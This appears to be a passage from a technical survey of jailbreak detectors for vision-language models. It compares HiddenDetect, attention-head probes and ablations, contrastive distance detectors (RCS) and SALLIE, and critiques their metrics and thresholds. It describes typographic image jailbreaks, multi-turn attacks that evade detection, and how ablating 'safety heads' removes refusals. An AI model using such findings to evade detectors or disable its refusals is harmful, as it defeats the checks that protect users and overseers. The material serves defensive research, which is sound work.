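| Unsafe 4: illegal surveillance | FigStep's typed request, slightly shortened, and its style of image text |
| Unsafe 5 and 6: manipulating medical records, and a role-play about ethnic cleansing | Text only, neither template |

Liu and colleagues' template tells the model that the bottom of the image shows a phrase for a product, then asks for detailed steps to make it. Unsafe prompts 1 and 2 use the same two sentences with "activity" in place of "product". Liu and colleagues use this wording only when the image combines a generated picture with written text. On average, this was the most successful of their three image types against LLaVA-1.5-7B.

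Unsafe prompt 4 has the same first sentence as the standard FigStep request, and its second sentence differs only in the ending. The text in the prompt's image starts with "Methods to", one of three openings that Gong and colleagues recommend because they lead the model to continue with a list.

The benign examples overlap with the tests too. Safe prompt 1, "What is x in the equation?", is also the first question in *MM-Vet*, which makes up the benign half of both image tests.

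Even if all twelve prompts were also in the test sets, removing them would hardly change an AUROC calculated from hundreds of prompts, so memorisation is a minor concern. The greater risk is that the chosen layers are those that best separate the formats of these particular benchmarks. They might then work less well on an attack with a different format, and the layer experiment suggests that a poor choice of layers can harm detection.

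A simple check would be to choose the layers using only unsafe prompts 3, 5 and 6, with safe prompts from a source other than MM-Vet, and then run the same tests. If the range of layers barely changed, the overlap wouldn't matter. Repeating the choice many times with different small sets of prompts would be better still, because it would also show how much the range depends on which prompts are used.

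### Setting the threshold

The threshold $t$ in HiddenDetect's algorithm is a fixed number that the user supplies, although the paper's introduction calls it adaptive. Jiang and colleagues suggest in their limitations section that future work could adjust it dynamically. They don't report the false positive rate or the share of harmful prompts caught at any threshold, so anyone deploying HiddenDetect would have to measure both.

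AUROC alone doesn't determine these numbers, but we can roughly estimate them by assuming that the areas for harmful and benign prompts follow normal distributions with the same spread. An AUROC of 0.997 then corresponds to catching about 94% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. With an AUROC of 0.846, the detector would catch only about 19% at that rate, or 42% at a false positive rate of 5%. The true figures could be better or worse if the distributions have different shapes. Still, the gap between LLaVA's results on MM-SafetyBench and FigStep images could easily be the difference between a useful filter and one that misses most attacks.

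A single threshold also has to work for all kinds of input. Each AUROC in the results table comes from one harmful set and its benign counterpart, so it doesn't show whether the same threshold would work for both text prompts and prompts with images. It might not, if images shift the scores. Pooling all the sets and choosing one threshold would test this.

One sentence in both versions of the paper, which describes benign prompts as projecting more strongly onto refusal in layers 22 to 24, is probably worded incorrectly. If it were true, a detector that flags high scores would tend to flag benign prompts in those layers, which would be hard to reconcile with the high AUROCs.

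Jiang and colleagues acknowledge two other limitations. HiddenDetect assumes that unsafe prompts always produce a distinctive pattern in the hidden states, so some attacks may evade it. It also only flags prompts and doesn't change the model's answer, so the operator has to decide whether to block a flagged prompt, replace the answer with a standard refusal or send the prompt to a slower check.

Several later detectors train more of their components on examples. *SALLIE* also needs only one forward pass and leaves the VLM unchanged, but it trains its classifiers on pooled text and image prompts. A detector can also use only benign examples and flag anything unusual, which avoids collecting attacks but could produce false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless inputs. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* reports that contrasting benign examples with malicious ones works better than using benign ones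 alone.

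## Attention heads that respond to harmful inputs

HiddenDetect measures whole hidden states, which combine the outputs of many components, while Zheng and colleagues read individual attention heads. They found a small set of heads whose outputs separate harmful from benign prompts after training on only one or two pairs of examples. A simple classifier on those heads cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench from 87.2% to 3.6%. Wang and colleagues also look for "safety heads", but choose those whose removal most changes the model's final hidden states. The two searches can find different heads, because a head can signal harm without affecting whether the model refuses.

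### What one head adds to a layer

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads. At the last-token position, each head computes a weighted average over the prompt. This average is the head's activation $a_l^h$, a vector of 128 numbers. The matrix $O_l^h$ converts it into a vector of 4,096 numbers, which the layer adds to the hidden state.

After the layer adds its heads' activations together, the hidden state no longer shows what each head contributed. A clear signal in one head can be faint in the total if the other 31 heads add large vectors unrelated to harm. Zheng and colleagues therefore record each head's activation before the addition.

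### Finding heads with one or two pairs

Their harmful examples are the 1,680 MM-SafetyBench prompts in the version with both a generated picture and written text. The benign examples are 1,680 prompts from an earlier study, which had GPT-4 write safe questions and turned them into images in the same way. For each head, Zheng and colleagues fit a linear probe with weights $\theta$:

$$g(a_l^h) = \text{sigmoid}(\theta \cdot a_l^h)$$

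When trained on 10% of the data, probes on more than half of the heads exceeded 80% accuracy. This test doesn't single out any heads, because harm, or something correlated with it in these datasets, is easy to detect almost anywhere in the model. Zheng and colleagues then reduced the training data to 0.1%, about two examples. Probes on most heads fell below 80% accuracy, but probes on a few heads stayed above it, and their accuracy varied little across 20 random choices of examples.

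A hypothetical example shows why less data makes the test more selective. Suppose two heads each produce two numbers, where the first depends on the input's harmfulness and the second on its topic.

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | (5, 1) or (5, −1) | (1, 5) or (1, −5) |
| Benign prompts | (−5, 1) or (−5, −1) | (−1, 5) or (−1, −5) |

With many training examples, a probe can learn to ignore the second number, and both heads reach 100%. If the probe is trained on only one harmful and one benign prompt, and these also differ in topic, its weights will roughly follow the difference between the two activations, which is (10, 2) for head A and (2, 10) for head B. A new harmful prompt on the benign prompt's topic then scores 48 with head A but −48 with head B, because the probe on head B has mostly learned the topic. A probe trained on very little data therefore works better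 on heads where harm is the largest difference between prompts.

The full procedure starts with a single pair and averages the validation accuracy of the best $k$ heads over 20 repeats. If the average is below a threshold, it adds another pair and tries again. Most datasets needed only one or two pairs, but the method also needs labelled validation prompts to rank the heads. Zheng and colleagues set aside 232 harmful prompts for training and validation and tested on the other 1,448.

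The detector, called SAHs, joins the activations of the chosen heads into one vector and applies logistic regression to it. With 32 heads, the vector has 4,096 numbers, as many as one hidden state, but they come from the most discriminative heads in the model instead of from everything in one layer.

### Results

The table gives Zheng and colleagues' results in per cent. The pass rate is the share of benign requests that the model answers.

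| Dataset | Model | ASR, no defence | ASR, SAHs | Pass rate, no defence | Pass rate, SAHs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 87.21 | 3.57 | 94.94 | 90.03 |
| MM-SafetyBench | MiniGPT4-7B | 77.74 | 4.77 | 93.39 | 91.62 |
| MM-SafetyBench | Qwen-VL-Chat | 91.85 | 3.46 | 97.14 | 96.49 |
| VLGuard | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.87 | 2.55 | 97.85 | 98.92 |
| VLGuard | MiniGPT4-7B | 46.42 | 1.72 | 99.11 | 99.28 |
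| VLGuard | Qwen-VL-Chat | 56.81 | 1.24 | 97.85 | 97.75 |

LLaVA would have answered most of these harmful prompts. The fall from 87.21% to 3.57% means that SAHs stopped at least 95% of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have succeeded. This is better evidence than Jiang and colleagues give for HiddenDetect, because their results don't show how many of the detected prompts the model would have refused anyway.

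Using SAHs roughly doubles LLaVA's refusals of benign requests on MM-SafetyBench, from 5.1% to 10.0%. Many of those requests concern politics, law, sex or health, so the rate for everyday questions is probably lower. LLaVA's score on MM-Vet hardly changed (31.7 without SAHs and 32.2 with them). AdaShield, a defence that adds a warning to the prompt, had an ASR of 14.76% with LLaVA but let only 66.85% of benign requests through.

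The ASR figures depend on a list of refusal phrases that includes "refrain" and "It's important to note", so a harmful answer containing either phrase counts as a refusal. This may be one reason Wang and colleagues measured a higher ASR, 97.86%, for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same version of MM-SafetyBench.

Zheng and colleagues also applied the heads and classifier from MM-SafetyBench to VLGuard without retraining. With LLaVA, accuracy was 88.6%, about ten points below that of a detector trained on VLGuard itself. Adding heads kept raising accuracy on MM-SafetyBench, but accuracy on VLGuard peaked at about 16 to 40 heads and then declined, presumably because the extra heads let the classifier fit details of MM-SafetyBench that don't occur in VLGuard. Randomly chosen heads transferred much worse than the selected ones.

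Detection accuracy also depends on where the activations are measured. On MM-SafetyBench, activations at the last prompt token gave 95.38% accuracy, compared with 67.11% for the average over all prompt tokens. Activations at the last step of generation gave 89.55%, so waiting for the answer would make detection slower and less accurate than using the last prompt token.

The selected heads also carry information about the topic of a request. In a test with 14 classes, one for benign prompts and one for each MM-SafetyBench scenario, a classifier on LLaVA's heads was 79.9% accurate, compared with about 7% for guessing. It classified every health question correctly but confused malware with other topics, and it assigned 21% of the benign prompts to a harmful category. The heads may therefore track a request's topic as well as its harmfulness, which would make "safety head" too narrow a name.

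### A warning instead of a flat refusal

When SAHs flags a prompt, it adds a warning that the input is unsafe and has the model reply to the extended prompt, rather than blocking the request. Zheng and colleagues chose this design to limit over-refusal, because a model that has only received a warning can still answer a harmless question that SAHs flagged by mistake.

The warning leaves little room for that, because it tells the model to refuse immediately and gives the exact sentence to use. A model that followed the warning would refuse every flagged request. For LLaVA, the complete system classified 93.10% of the MM-SafetyBench prompts correctly, compared with 95.38% for the detector in the separate test of positions, so there is no sign that the second step corrects many mistakes.

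Unflagged prompts also get a note that the input "has been verified as safe". This may prevent needless refusals of benign requests, which could explain why LLaVA's pass rate on VLGuard rose slightly with SAHs. But the note could also make the model more willing to answer a harmful prompt that the detector missed. Leaving unflagged prompts unchanged would avoid this risk.

The detector is fast because it needs only the pass that produces the first token. On MM-SafetyBench, it ran 61 times faster than the detection stage of ECSO, a defence that turns images into text descriptions. Logistic regression took 0.07 seconds, compared with 0.14 for a support vector machine and 0.25 for a small neural network, and had the lowest attack success rate of the three.

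The complete system was faster than the unprotected model, presumably because a one-sentence refusal takes less time to write than a full harmful answer. This advantage would disappear in ordinary use, because most requests are benign and the system has to process each benign prompt twice, once for the detector and again with the added note.

### Removing the heads

The probes show only that the heads' activations differ between harmful and benign prompts. To test whether the heads affect refusals, Zheng and colleagues removed 32 of them by multiplying their weights by a number close to zero. When they used 0.1% of the data to find the heads, removing them lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts by about 15 percentage points and hardly changed the MM-Vet score.

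Zheng and colleagues write that the refusal rate "steadily increases" as they remove more safety heads, but "increases" is almost certainly a mistake. They had just reported the 15-point drop, and their abstract states that removal leads to higher attack success rates (ASRs), which means fewer refusals. In a table of results on images with adversarial noise, the ASR was also higher after removal: 65.1% with all heads in place, 70.8% without 16 of them, 69.9% without 32 and 93.4% without 64.

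The comparison with random heads has the same problem. According to the text, removing 32 random heads raised the refusal rate, but the next result, a fall, is described as "also" reducing it. If removing random heads did lower the refusal rate, a fall alone doesn't distinguish safety heads from other heads. The difference is that the model still worked after the safety heads were removed. After random heads were removed, it gave irrelevant replies, which are counted as successful attacks under the keyword measure.

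*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) calls head removal the strongest available method for establishing causal relationships in neural networks, but the result depends heavily on how the head is removed. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two ways of zeroing a head on a copying task. A common shortcut zeroes part of the attention module's output, after the output matrix has mixed the heads together. Its effects were almost uncorrelated (0.057) with those of zeroing each head before the mixing, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

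According to the same paper, the effect should be larger than that of matched controls on held-out data. For safety heads, a good control would be other sets of 32 heads whose removal leaves the MM-Vet score equally intact. If removing those sets also lowered the refusal rate by 15 points, the selected heads would have no special role.

### Counting heads with and without images

Zheng and colleagues propose that visual training makes a model more vulnerable by leaving it with fewer safety heads. They found that LLaVA had fewer safety heads with images than with text-only input, and its refusal rate was 24% lower. Safety fine-tuning raised the refusal rate from 41.92% to 81.28%, and the number of safety heads also rose.

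"Text-only" here means LLaVA run without an image, so both conditions use the same weights. The comparison shows that fewer heads separate harmful from benign prompts when the harm is in an image, which fits the earlier evidence that images weaken the signal. It doesn't show that visual training destroyed any heads, which would require giving the same text prompts to LLaVA and to the language model it was built from.

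The fine-tuning result does compare different weights, but the cause could run in either direction. A model that refuses more often will have more activations that reflect the coming refusal, and probes will find more heads that separate harmful prompts from benign ones. The extra heads could therefore be a consequence of the refusals. (The starting rate of 41.92% is also far above the 12.8% that the table of results implies for LLaVA, so the two experiments must have used different prompts or scoring.)

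### Heads chosen by their effect on the final layer

Wang and colleagues adapted a score that Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, developed for text models. They collected 100 MM-SafetyBench prompts that the model refused and recorded the final-layer activations for each. Singular value decomposition splits such a table of activations into components of decreasing size. They kept the top left singular vector $u$, removed one head, computed the vector again as $u_{\setminus h}$, and took the angle between the two:

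$$R(h) = \arccos |u \cdot u_{\setminus h}|$$

A head with a large angle strongly changes the final-layer representation of refused prompts. Wang and colleagues computed the same score on 100 ordinary questions about photographs and dropped the heads that also ranked highly there, to exclude heads that matter for prompts in general.

The score can miss a head that affects every prompt alike, even if removing it would push all refused prompts towards compliance. Zhou and colleagues give each prompt one row, so $u$ has one entry per prompt, not one per dimension of the hidden state. Suppose two prompts have final states (3, 0) and (4, 0), which gives $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. If removing a head turns them into (0, 3) and (0, 4), both states rotate by 90 degrees, but $u$ stays the same, so the head scores zero. If removal instead shortens the second state to (1, 0) and rotates neither, $u$ becomes (0.95,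 0.32) and the head scores about 35 degrees. If each prompt had a column instead of a row, the score would measure rotation in the hidden states themselves.

In the models Wang and colleagues tested, the highest-scoring heads lie mostly in the early layers. Removing the top five raised the ASR by 59 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5-7B and by 67 in MiniGPT-v2-7B. Both figures cover only prompts that the model had originally refused, so the ASR started at zero. The paper's introduction gives an average rise of 47%. If that covers the same measurement in all three models, the ASR of the third, Qwen-VL-7B, rose by only about 15 points.

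These figures are on a different scale from Zheng and colleagues' 15-point fall. If LLaVA refused 41.92% of prompts before the removal, a 15-point fall means it stopped refusing about 36% of the prompts it had previously refused. That is still less than 59%, even though Zheng and colleagues removed 32 heads instead of five.

The two groups also seem to have removed heads in different ways. Wang and colleagues used Zhou and colleagues' "undifferentiated attention", which makes a head give equal weight to every position it can see. In a 600-token prompt, a head that had put 85% of its weight on one word now puts 0.17% on it. The head still adds a vector to the hidden state, but that vector is a plain average of the prompt. Zheng and colleagues describe the heads' activations as zeroed, which suggests that those heads added almost nothing.

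The method used to disable a head can decide the result. Zhou and colleagues tested two methods on Llama-2-7b-chat with a set of malicious instructions, disabling between one and five heads. Making the heads spread their attention equally across tokens raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 68 points on average, while shrinking their output raised it by 2. The heads were selected separately for each method, and the two top-ten lists barely overlapped. Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads work by picking out the crucial words. Another possibility is that a misleading average from a head disrupts later layers more than a near-zero output does.

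A simpler explanation for part of Wang and colleagues' result is that some of the heads on their list may just read text in images. Their harmful prompts have text written in the image, and photographs of everyday scenes mostly don't, so a text-reading head would rank highly on the harmful prompts and lower on the photographs, and would stay on the list. Without that head, the model might fail to read the harmful phrase and describe the picture instead, which a keyword count records as a successful attack. Scoring the replies for harmful content would rule this out.

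Keyword counts can also overstate refusals by including confused replies that begin like one. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) found that, with 200 attention heads removed, a Qwen model began 46% of its replies with "I'm sorry, but I'm not sure what you mean by".

Findings from other work on text models differ on whether the important heads come early. The most important head that Zhou and colleagues found in Llama-2-7b-chat is in layer 2, and *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) also places the most influential refusal heads in the lower layers. Removing those heads cut refusals more than removing random heads did. But *ASGuard* (2025), which reran Zhou and colleagues' algorithm, found important heads spread over early and late layers, and *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* found them mainly in the middle to upper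 layers of Llama-2. A change in an early layer passes through more layers before the output, so a score based on the final layer may favour early heads regardless of their function.

### Predicting harm and causing refusal

As in the soft-prompt experiment in *SafetyReminder*, a readable harm signal in LLaVA's heads was not enough to make the model refuse.

One reason is that the probe and the rest of the model can use different parts of a head's activation. If $d$ is a direction in the hidden state that leads to refusal, the head's direct contribution to refusal is

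$$d \cdot (O_l^h a_l^h) = (O_l^{h\top} d) \cdot a_l^h$$

The probe computes $\theta \cdot a_l^h$ instead. Suppose the activation has two numbers, with $\theta = (1, 0)$ and $O_l^{h\top} d = (0, 1)$. If harmful and benign prompts differ only in the first number, the probe separates them perfectly, but the head contributes equally to refusal for both. Removing the head would not directly change the difference in refusals between harmful and benign prompts.

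Redundancy can also hide a head's influence. With enough training data, probes on over half of LLaVA's heads were accurate, so removing one head may change little because later layers can get the same information from others. Conversely, a head that adds the same vector to every prompt is useless for prediction, but refusal may still depend on that vector.

Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, measured the gap between prediction and causation in three VLMs, using whole hidden states rather than single heads. They paired images for questions such as "Can I swim here now?", so that the activity was safe in one image and unsafe in the other. The model had to answer "Yes" if it was safe and "No" if not. They tested where the last-token state predicts this verdict, and where replacing that state with the one from the paired image changes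 the verdict.

In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has 64 layers, the state predicted the verdict with an AUROC above 0.9 from layer 40. But inserting the complete state from the safe image moved the verdict only 8.6% of the way towards "safe" at layer 43, compared with 51.3% at layer 44. The later layers can still use the image positions, which the replacement left unchanged, and this probably restores the original verdict. The gap between the layer where the state predicted the verdict and the layer where replacing it had a large effect was six layers in Gemma-3-12B, and there was no gap in InternVL3-8B.

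The same readings predicted the models' own verdicts much better than they predicted the correct ones. Where replacement started to work, the AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.995 for the models' verdicts, but it levelled off between 0.75 and 0.82 for the annotators' labels. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues leave open whether a correct judgement exists elsewhere in the model. If safety heads behave the same way, a detector built on them will miss harmful images that the model misjudges.

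Heads can also suppress refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identified such heads in text-only reasoning models, and scaling down 3% of them brought the rate of harmful outputs below 10%. A head like this might predict harm well if it is most active on harmful prompts, even though removing it would make the model safer. In VLMs, *Internal Activation Revision* (2025) improved safety by adjusting the activations of selected heads instead of removing the heads. This shows that head activations can control a model's behaviour, but not that those heads determine whether the unmodified model refuses.

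*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) distinguishes heads that recognise harm from those that carry out the refusal by scaling their activations and checking whether the model's judgement of harm changes. Heads that recognise harm should be more useful for detecting jailbreaks, since heads that carry out refusals should be inactive when a jailbreak succeeds. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that safety-related activations in text models can persist when an attack succeeds. Its detector selects the components whose activations overlap least between harmful and benign prompts, whether or not they belong to the specialised heads identified in its analysis.

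## Detectors trained on hidden states

HiddenDetect compares every prompt with the same 20 words, so it can miss signs of harm that don't make those words more prominent. Several other detectors are trained on labelled examples and classify a new prompt by whether its hidden states resemble those of harmful or benign prompts. Their published AUROCs are often above 0.95, but a detector may measure harm, the style of an attack or the topic of a request, depending on its training examples.

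Suppose a hidden state has three numbers, one each for refusal, harm and text in the image. Successful FigStep jailbreaks might be at (0, 1, 1) and ordinary questions about photographs at (0, 0, 0). A detector that uses only the refusal number can't separate them. A linear probe can, using the difference between the two groups, (0, 1, 1), as its weights. It then scores the jailbreaks 2 and the ordinary questions 0, with a threshold of 1. But a harmless photograph of a street sign, at (0, 0, 1), and a harmful picture without text, at (0, 1, 0), both score 1, exactly at the threshold. The probe can't learn from its training data which of the two numbers matters, because harm and text always occur together there.

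### Measuring distance to both classes

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* presents Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), which uses the last token's hidden state at one middle layer, chosen with the paper's geometric separation score. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.6-7B, one version of the detector had an AUROC of 0.977 with the last token, but 0.908 with the average of the last five tokens and 0.727 with the average of all tokens.

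A hidden state in this model has 4,096 numbers, too many for stable distance estimates from about 2,000 training examples. A small three-layer network therefore compresses it into a vector $z$ of 256 numbers. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses. The first depends on which dataset each example comes from:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} = \sum_{\text{same dataset}} \|z_i - z_j\| + \sum_{\text{different datasets}} \max(0,\; m_d - \|z_i - z_j\|)$$

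This pulls examples from the same dataset together and pushes different datasets apart until they are at least $m_d$ away from each other. The second loss does the same for the centres $\mu$ of the benign and malicious examples, with five times the weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} = \max(0,\; m_s - \|\mu_{\text{benign}} - \mu_{\text{malicious}}\|)$$

The first loss uses no safety labels and trains the network to recognise datasets, which seems risky for a detector of harm. But it evidently does more than help the network recognise its training sets, because removing it lowered the AUROC of one version from 0.988 to 0.924 on test data drawn mostly from new datasets. Removing the second loss lowered the AUROC to 0.906.

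RCS then scores a prompt by its distance to the benign data minus its distance to the malicious data. A high score means that the prompt is closer to the malicious data. Mahalanobis Contrastive Detection (MCD) summarises each training dataset $d$ by its mean $\mu_d$ and covariance $\Sigma_d$, and measures distance in units of the dataset's own spread:

$$D_d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu_d)^\top \Sigma_d^{-1}(z-\mu_d)}$$

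$$s_{\text{MCD}} = \min_{d\,\in\,\text{benign}} D_d(z) \;-\; \min_{d\,\in\,\text{malicious}} D_d(z)$$

In an invented two-dimensional example, the benign dataset is centred on (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 2 horizontally and 1 vertically. The malicious dataset is centred on (6, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions.

| New prompt | Position | Distance to benign | Distance to malicious | Score |
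|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 5.0 | −4.5 |
| Jailbreak | (5, 0) | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Unusual but harmless | (0, 10) | 10.0 | 11.7 | −1.7 |
| Unusual but harmless | (10, 10) | 11.2 | 10.8 | 0.4 |

A detector fitted only to the benign data that flagged every distance above 2 would flag the last three prompts. With a threshold of zero, MCD doesn't flag the prompt at (0, 10), because it is further from the malicious data than from the benign data. It still flags the one at (10, 10), which is closer to the malicious data. Comparing the two distances therefore reduces false alarms on unfamiliar prompts but doesn't eliminate them.

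K-nearest Contrastive Detection (KCD) needs no assumption about the shape of the data. It scales each vector to length 1 and compares the distances to the $k$-th nearest benign and the $k$-th nearest malicious training example:

$$s_{\text{KCD}} = \|z - z^{\text{benign}}_{(k)}\| - \|z - z^{\text{malicious}}_{(k)}\|$$

The paper uses $k=50$ to limit the influence of outliers. Suppose a benign prompt's three nearest benign examples are at distances 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and its three nearest malicious ones at 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0. With $k=1$, the single stray example at 0.1 gives a score of 0.2, and the detector raises a false alarm. With $k=3$, the score is −0.5.

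The theoretical argument for both versions comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For a given false positive rate, comparing the likelihood ratio $p(x \mid \text{malicious})/p(x \mid \text{benign})$ with a threshold catches the most malicious prompts. The MCD score isn't generally monotonically related to this ratio, contrary to the paper's claim. For two Gaussians whose covariances have the same determinant, the log of the ratio is half the difference between the squared distances to the benign and malicious means. A prompt at distances 2 and 1 from these means has an MCD score of 1 and a log ratio of 1.5, while one at distances 10 and 9.5 has a lower MCD score, 0.5, but a higher log ratio, 4.9. MCD's ranking may be safer in practice, because the Gaussian model is least reliable far from the training data.

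### Results on unseen attacks

The training set has 1,000 benign prompts from Alpaca, OpenAssistant and MM-Vet, and 1,000 malicious ones from AdvBench, DAN (a collection of role-play jailbreaks) and two of the attack families in JailbreakV-28K. The test set uses different data. Its benign prompts come from XSTest, FigTxt and VizWiz (questions about photographs), and its 900 malicious ones come from XSTest, FigTxt, a set of adversarially altered images, and FigStep, the third attack family in JailbreakV-28K. The table gives averages over 20 training runs.

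| Model and layer | Version | AUROC | Malicious prompts caught | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, 16 | MCD | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, 16 | KCD | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 22 | MCD | 0.981 | 98.2% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 22 | KCD | 0.961 | 96.3% | 18.7% |
| InternVL3-8B, 21 | MCD | 0.962 | 95.2% | 17.0% |
| InternVL3-8B, 21 | KCD | 0.926 | 97.5% | 15.5% |

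GradSafe's AUROC on the same data was between 0.720 and 0.802. RCS's results are strong, but only some of the test prompts are unseen kinds of attack. Of the 900 malicious prompts, 550 are plain harmful text requests, similar to the AdvBench prompts used in training. The paper pools the results, so the AUROC on the 350 image attacks is unknown. For MCD on LLaVA, it must be at least about 0.96 to produce the pooled figure of 0.986, even if the detector ranked every text prompt perfectly. For KCD on InternVL3, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.81.

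The false positive rates are a bigger problem. RCS chooses its threshold on a held-out part of the training data, and then flags between 10% and 24% of benign prompts from new datasets. The paper suggests that operators could set a stricter threshold to keep the false positive rate below 1%, but doesn't report how many attacks the detector would then catch. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, MCD on LLaVA would catch about 78% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, and KCD on InternVL3 about 39%.

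Results also vary between training runs. For KCD on LLaVA, the standard deviation of the FPR was 6.1 percentage points, and the best run had an FPR of 1.7%. The paper attributes the variation to the compression network, which has about a million parameters, or roughly 500 per training example. The network matters more for some models than for others. Without it, KCD's AUROC was still 0.961 on LLaVA, but at layer 20 of InternVL3 it fell from 0.930 to 0.846.

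Using the protected model's own hidden states seems to help detection, especially in LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, but much of the gain comes from using both benign and malicious examples. A classifier trained on embeddings from FLAVA, a separate image-and-text model, had an AUROC of only 0.617. The paper presents this as proof that hidden states are essential, but its JailDAM baseline contradicts that claim. JailDAM, a detector that uses embeddings from CLIP, reached 0.789 when trained on benign examples alone and 0.915 when it also modelled malicious ones, close to the 0.926 of KCD on InternVL3.

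RCS does badly on attacks that resemble benign prompts. Each attack in SafeMTData starts with innocent-looking requests and becomes more harmful over several turns. RCS had an accuracy of 11.2% when its training data included no examples of such attacks. Adding five to ten examples improved its accuracy greatly, and RCS still worked on the original data. An operator could therefore update RCS quickly after discovering a new attack, but the first attempts would probably get through.

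### SALLIE's neighbour votes

*SALLIE* also compares a prompt with stored examples, but without training a compression network. At each layer $l$, it finds the $k$ stored hidden states most similar to the new one by cosine similarity, and computes the share that belong to malicious examples. It then averages the shares over a range of layers $R$:

$$p_l(x) = \frac{\text{malicious examples among the } k \text{ nearest at layer } l}{k}, \qquad \bar{p}(x) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{l \in R} p_l(x)$$

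If the five nearest neighbours include four malicious ones at one layer, five at the next and three at the layer after that, the shares are 0.8, 1.0 and 0.6, and the score is 0.8. Some configurations first reduce the dimensionality of the hidden states with principal component analysis, which uses no safety labels.

The stored set is much larger than RCS's, with about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious examples. The malicious class also includes prompt injections, which try to override an application's instructions through text or images from an untrusted source. About 20,000 more labelled examples are used to choose the settings. In every case, the settings are chosen to miss as few attacks as possible while flagging at most 0.1% of the benign validation prompts.

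SALLIE's authors compare three ways of calibrating the detector, always with separate settings for text and image inputs:

- Shared calibration uses the same $k$, number of principal components, relative layer range and threshold for every model.
- Threshold-only calibration keeps the shared settings but chooses a new threshold for each model.
- Full calibration chooses all the settings separately for each model.

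The shared settings come from tests on Gemma-3-4B and Phi-3.5-Vision. Gemma-4-E2B was not used to choose them, so its results show whether the settings transfer to another model. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | Input | Shared | Threshold only | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Text | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Image | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | Text | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
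| Phi-3.5-Vision | Image | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | Text | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | Image | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Text | 0.62 | 0.79 | – |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Image | 0.68 | 0.98 | – |

For images in Gemma-4, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.61 raised F1 from 0.68 to 0.98. The detector then caught 623 of 646 attacks and flagged 3 of 460 benign prompts. At 0.90 it must have caught only about half the attacks. The information needed to tell attacks from benign prompts was therefore available with the shared settings, but the threshold was too high for this model.

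Only the settings transferred to Gemma-4. The detector still needed Gemma-4's own stored hidden states for all of the roughly 65,000 examples, and labelled validation prompts to set the new threshold. The shared settings failed to transfer to SmolVLM2, where no threshold for text could meet the limit on false alarms.

Full calibration can do worse than changing the threshold alone. For images in Phi-3.5, it set the threshold to 0.06. With 11 neighbours at each of eight layers, the detector then flags a prompt if roughly six of its 88 neighbours are malicious. About 31% of the stored examples are malicious, so even a prompt with randomly chosen neighbours would score well above this threshold. The detector met the 0.1% limit on the 1,000 validation images, which all came from a single benign source, but flagged 10.7% of the benign test images. For Gemma-3, full calibration set the threshold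 to 0.95, so a score of 0.5 that would be flagged for an image in Phi-3.5 would not be flagged in Gemma-3.

Averages also hide failures on individual sources. With full calibration, the Gemma-3 detector missed all 140 prompt injections from the ASTRA benchmark, which were converted to images of text for the test, but caught 99% of those from another benchmark, VPI-Bench. The Phi-3.5 detector caught all the attacks from both. All 200 image jailbreaks in the test come from FigStep, so the results don't show how well SALLIE detects harmful pictures without text.

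### Comparing SALLIE with RCS

SALLIE compares its own detector with KCD on the same data and hidden states, and the ranking depends on the metric. On Phi-3.5, KCD had the higher F1 (0.91 against 0.87), but SALLIE had slightly higher balanced accuracy (0.875 against 0.871), which is the average of the shares of malicious and benign prompts classified correctly.

The two detectors operated at very different thresholds. KCD caught about 96% of the attacks and flagged about 22% of the benign prompts, while SALLIE caught 80% and flagged 4.9%. F1 favours KCD because F1 ignores correctly accepted benign prompts and the test contains more attacks than benign prompts. In traffic with 10 harmful inputs in 10,000, KCD would raise about 2,200 false alarms and SALLIE about 490. The lower false-alarm rate makes SALLIE preferable for most uses, but it doesn't show that SALLIE's score separates the classes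 better, since a stricter threshold would also reduce KCD's false alarms. Comparing the AUROCs, or the share of attacks caught at the same FPR, would be fairer.

(SALLIE's introduction gives "0.32" for KCD straight after SALLIE's F1 of 0.87 and its textual FPR of 0.005. The figure is KCD's FPR on text, not its F1.)

On Gemma-3, SALLIE scored higher than KCD on both F1 (0.84 against 0.81) and balanced accuracy (0.85 against 0.80). However, KCD's figures are averages of three training runs with F1 scores of 0.88, 0.89 and 0.65, so two of the three runs beat SALLIE on F1. An operator could probably avoid a run as poor as the third by comparing several on validation data. SALLIE has the practical advantage of giving the same result every time, because it has no random training step.

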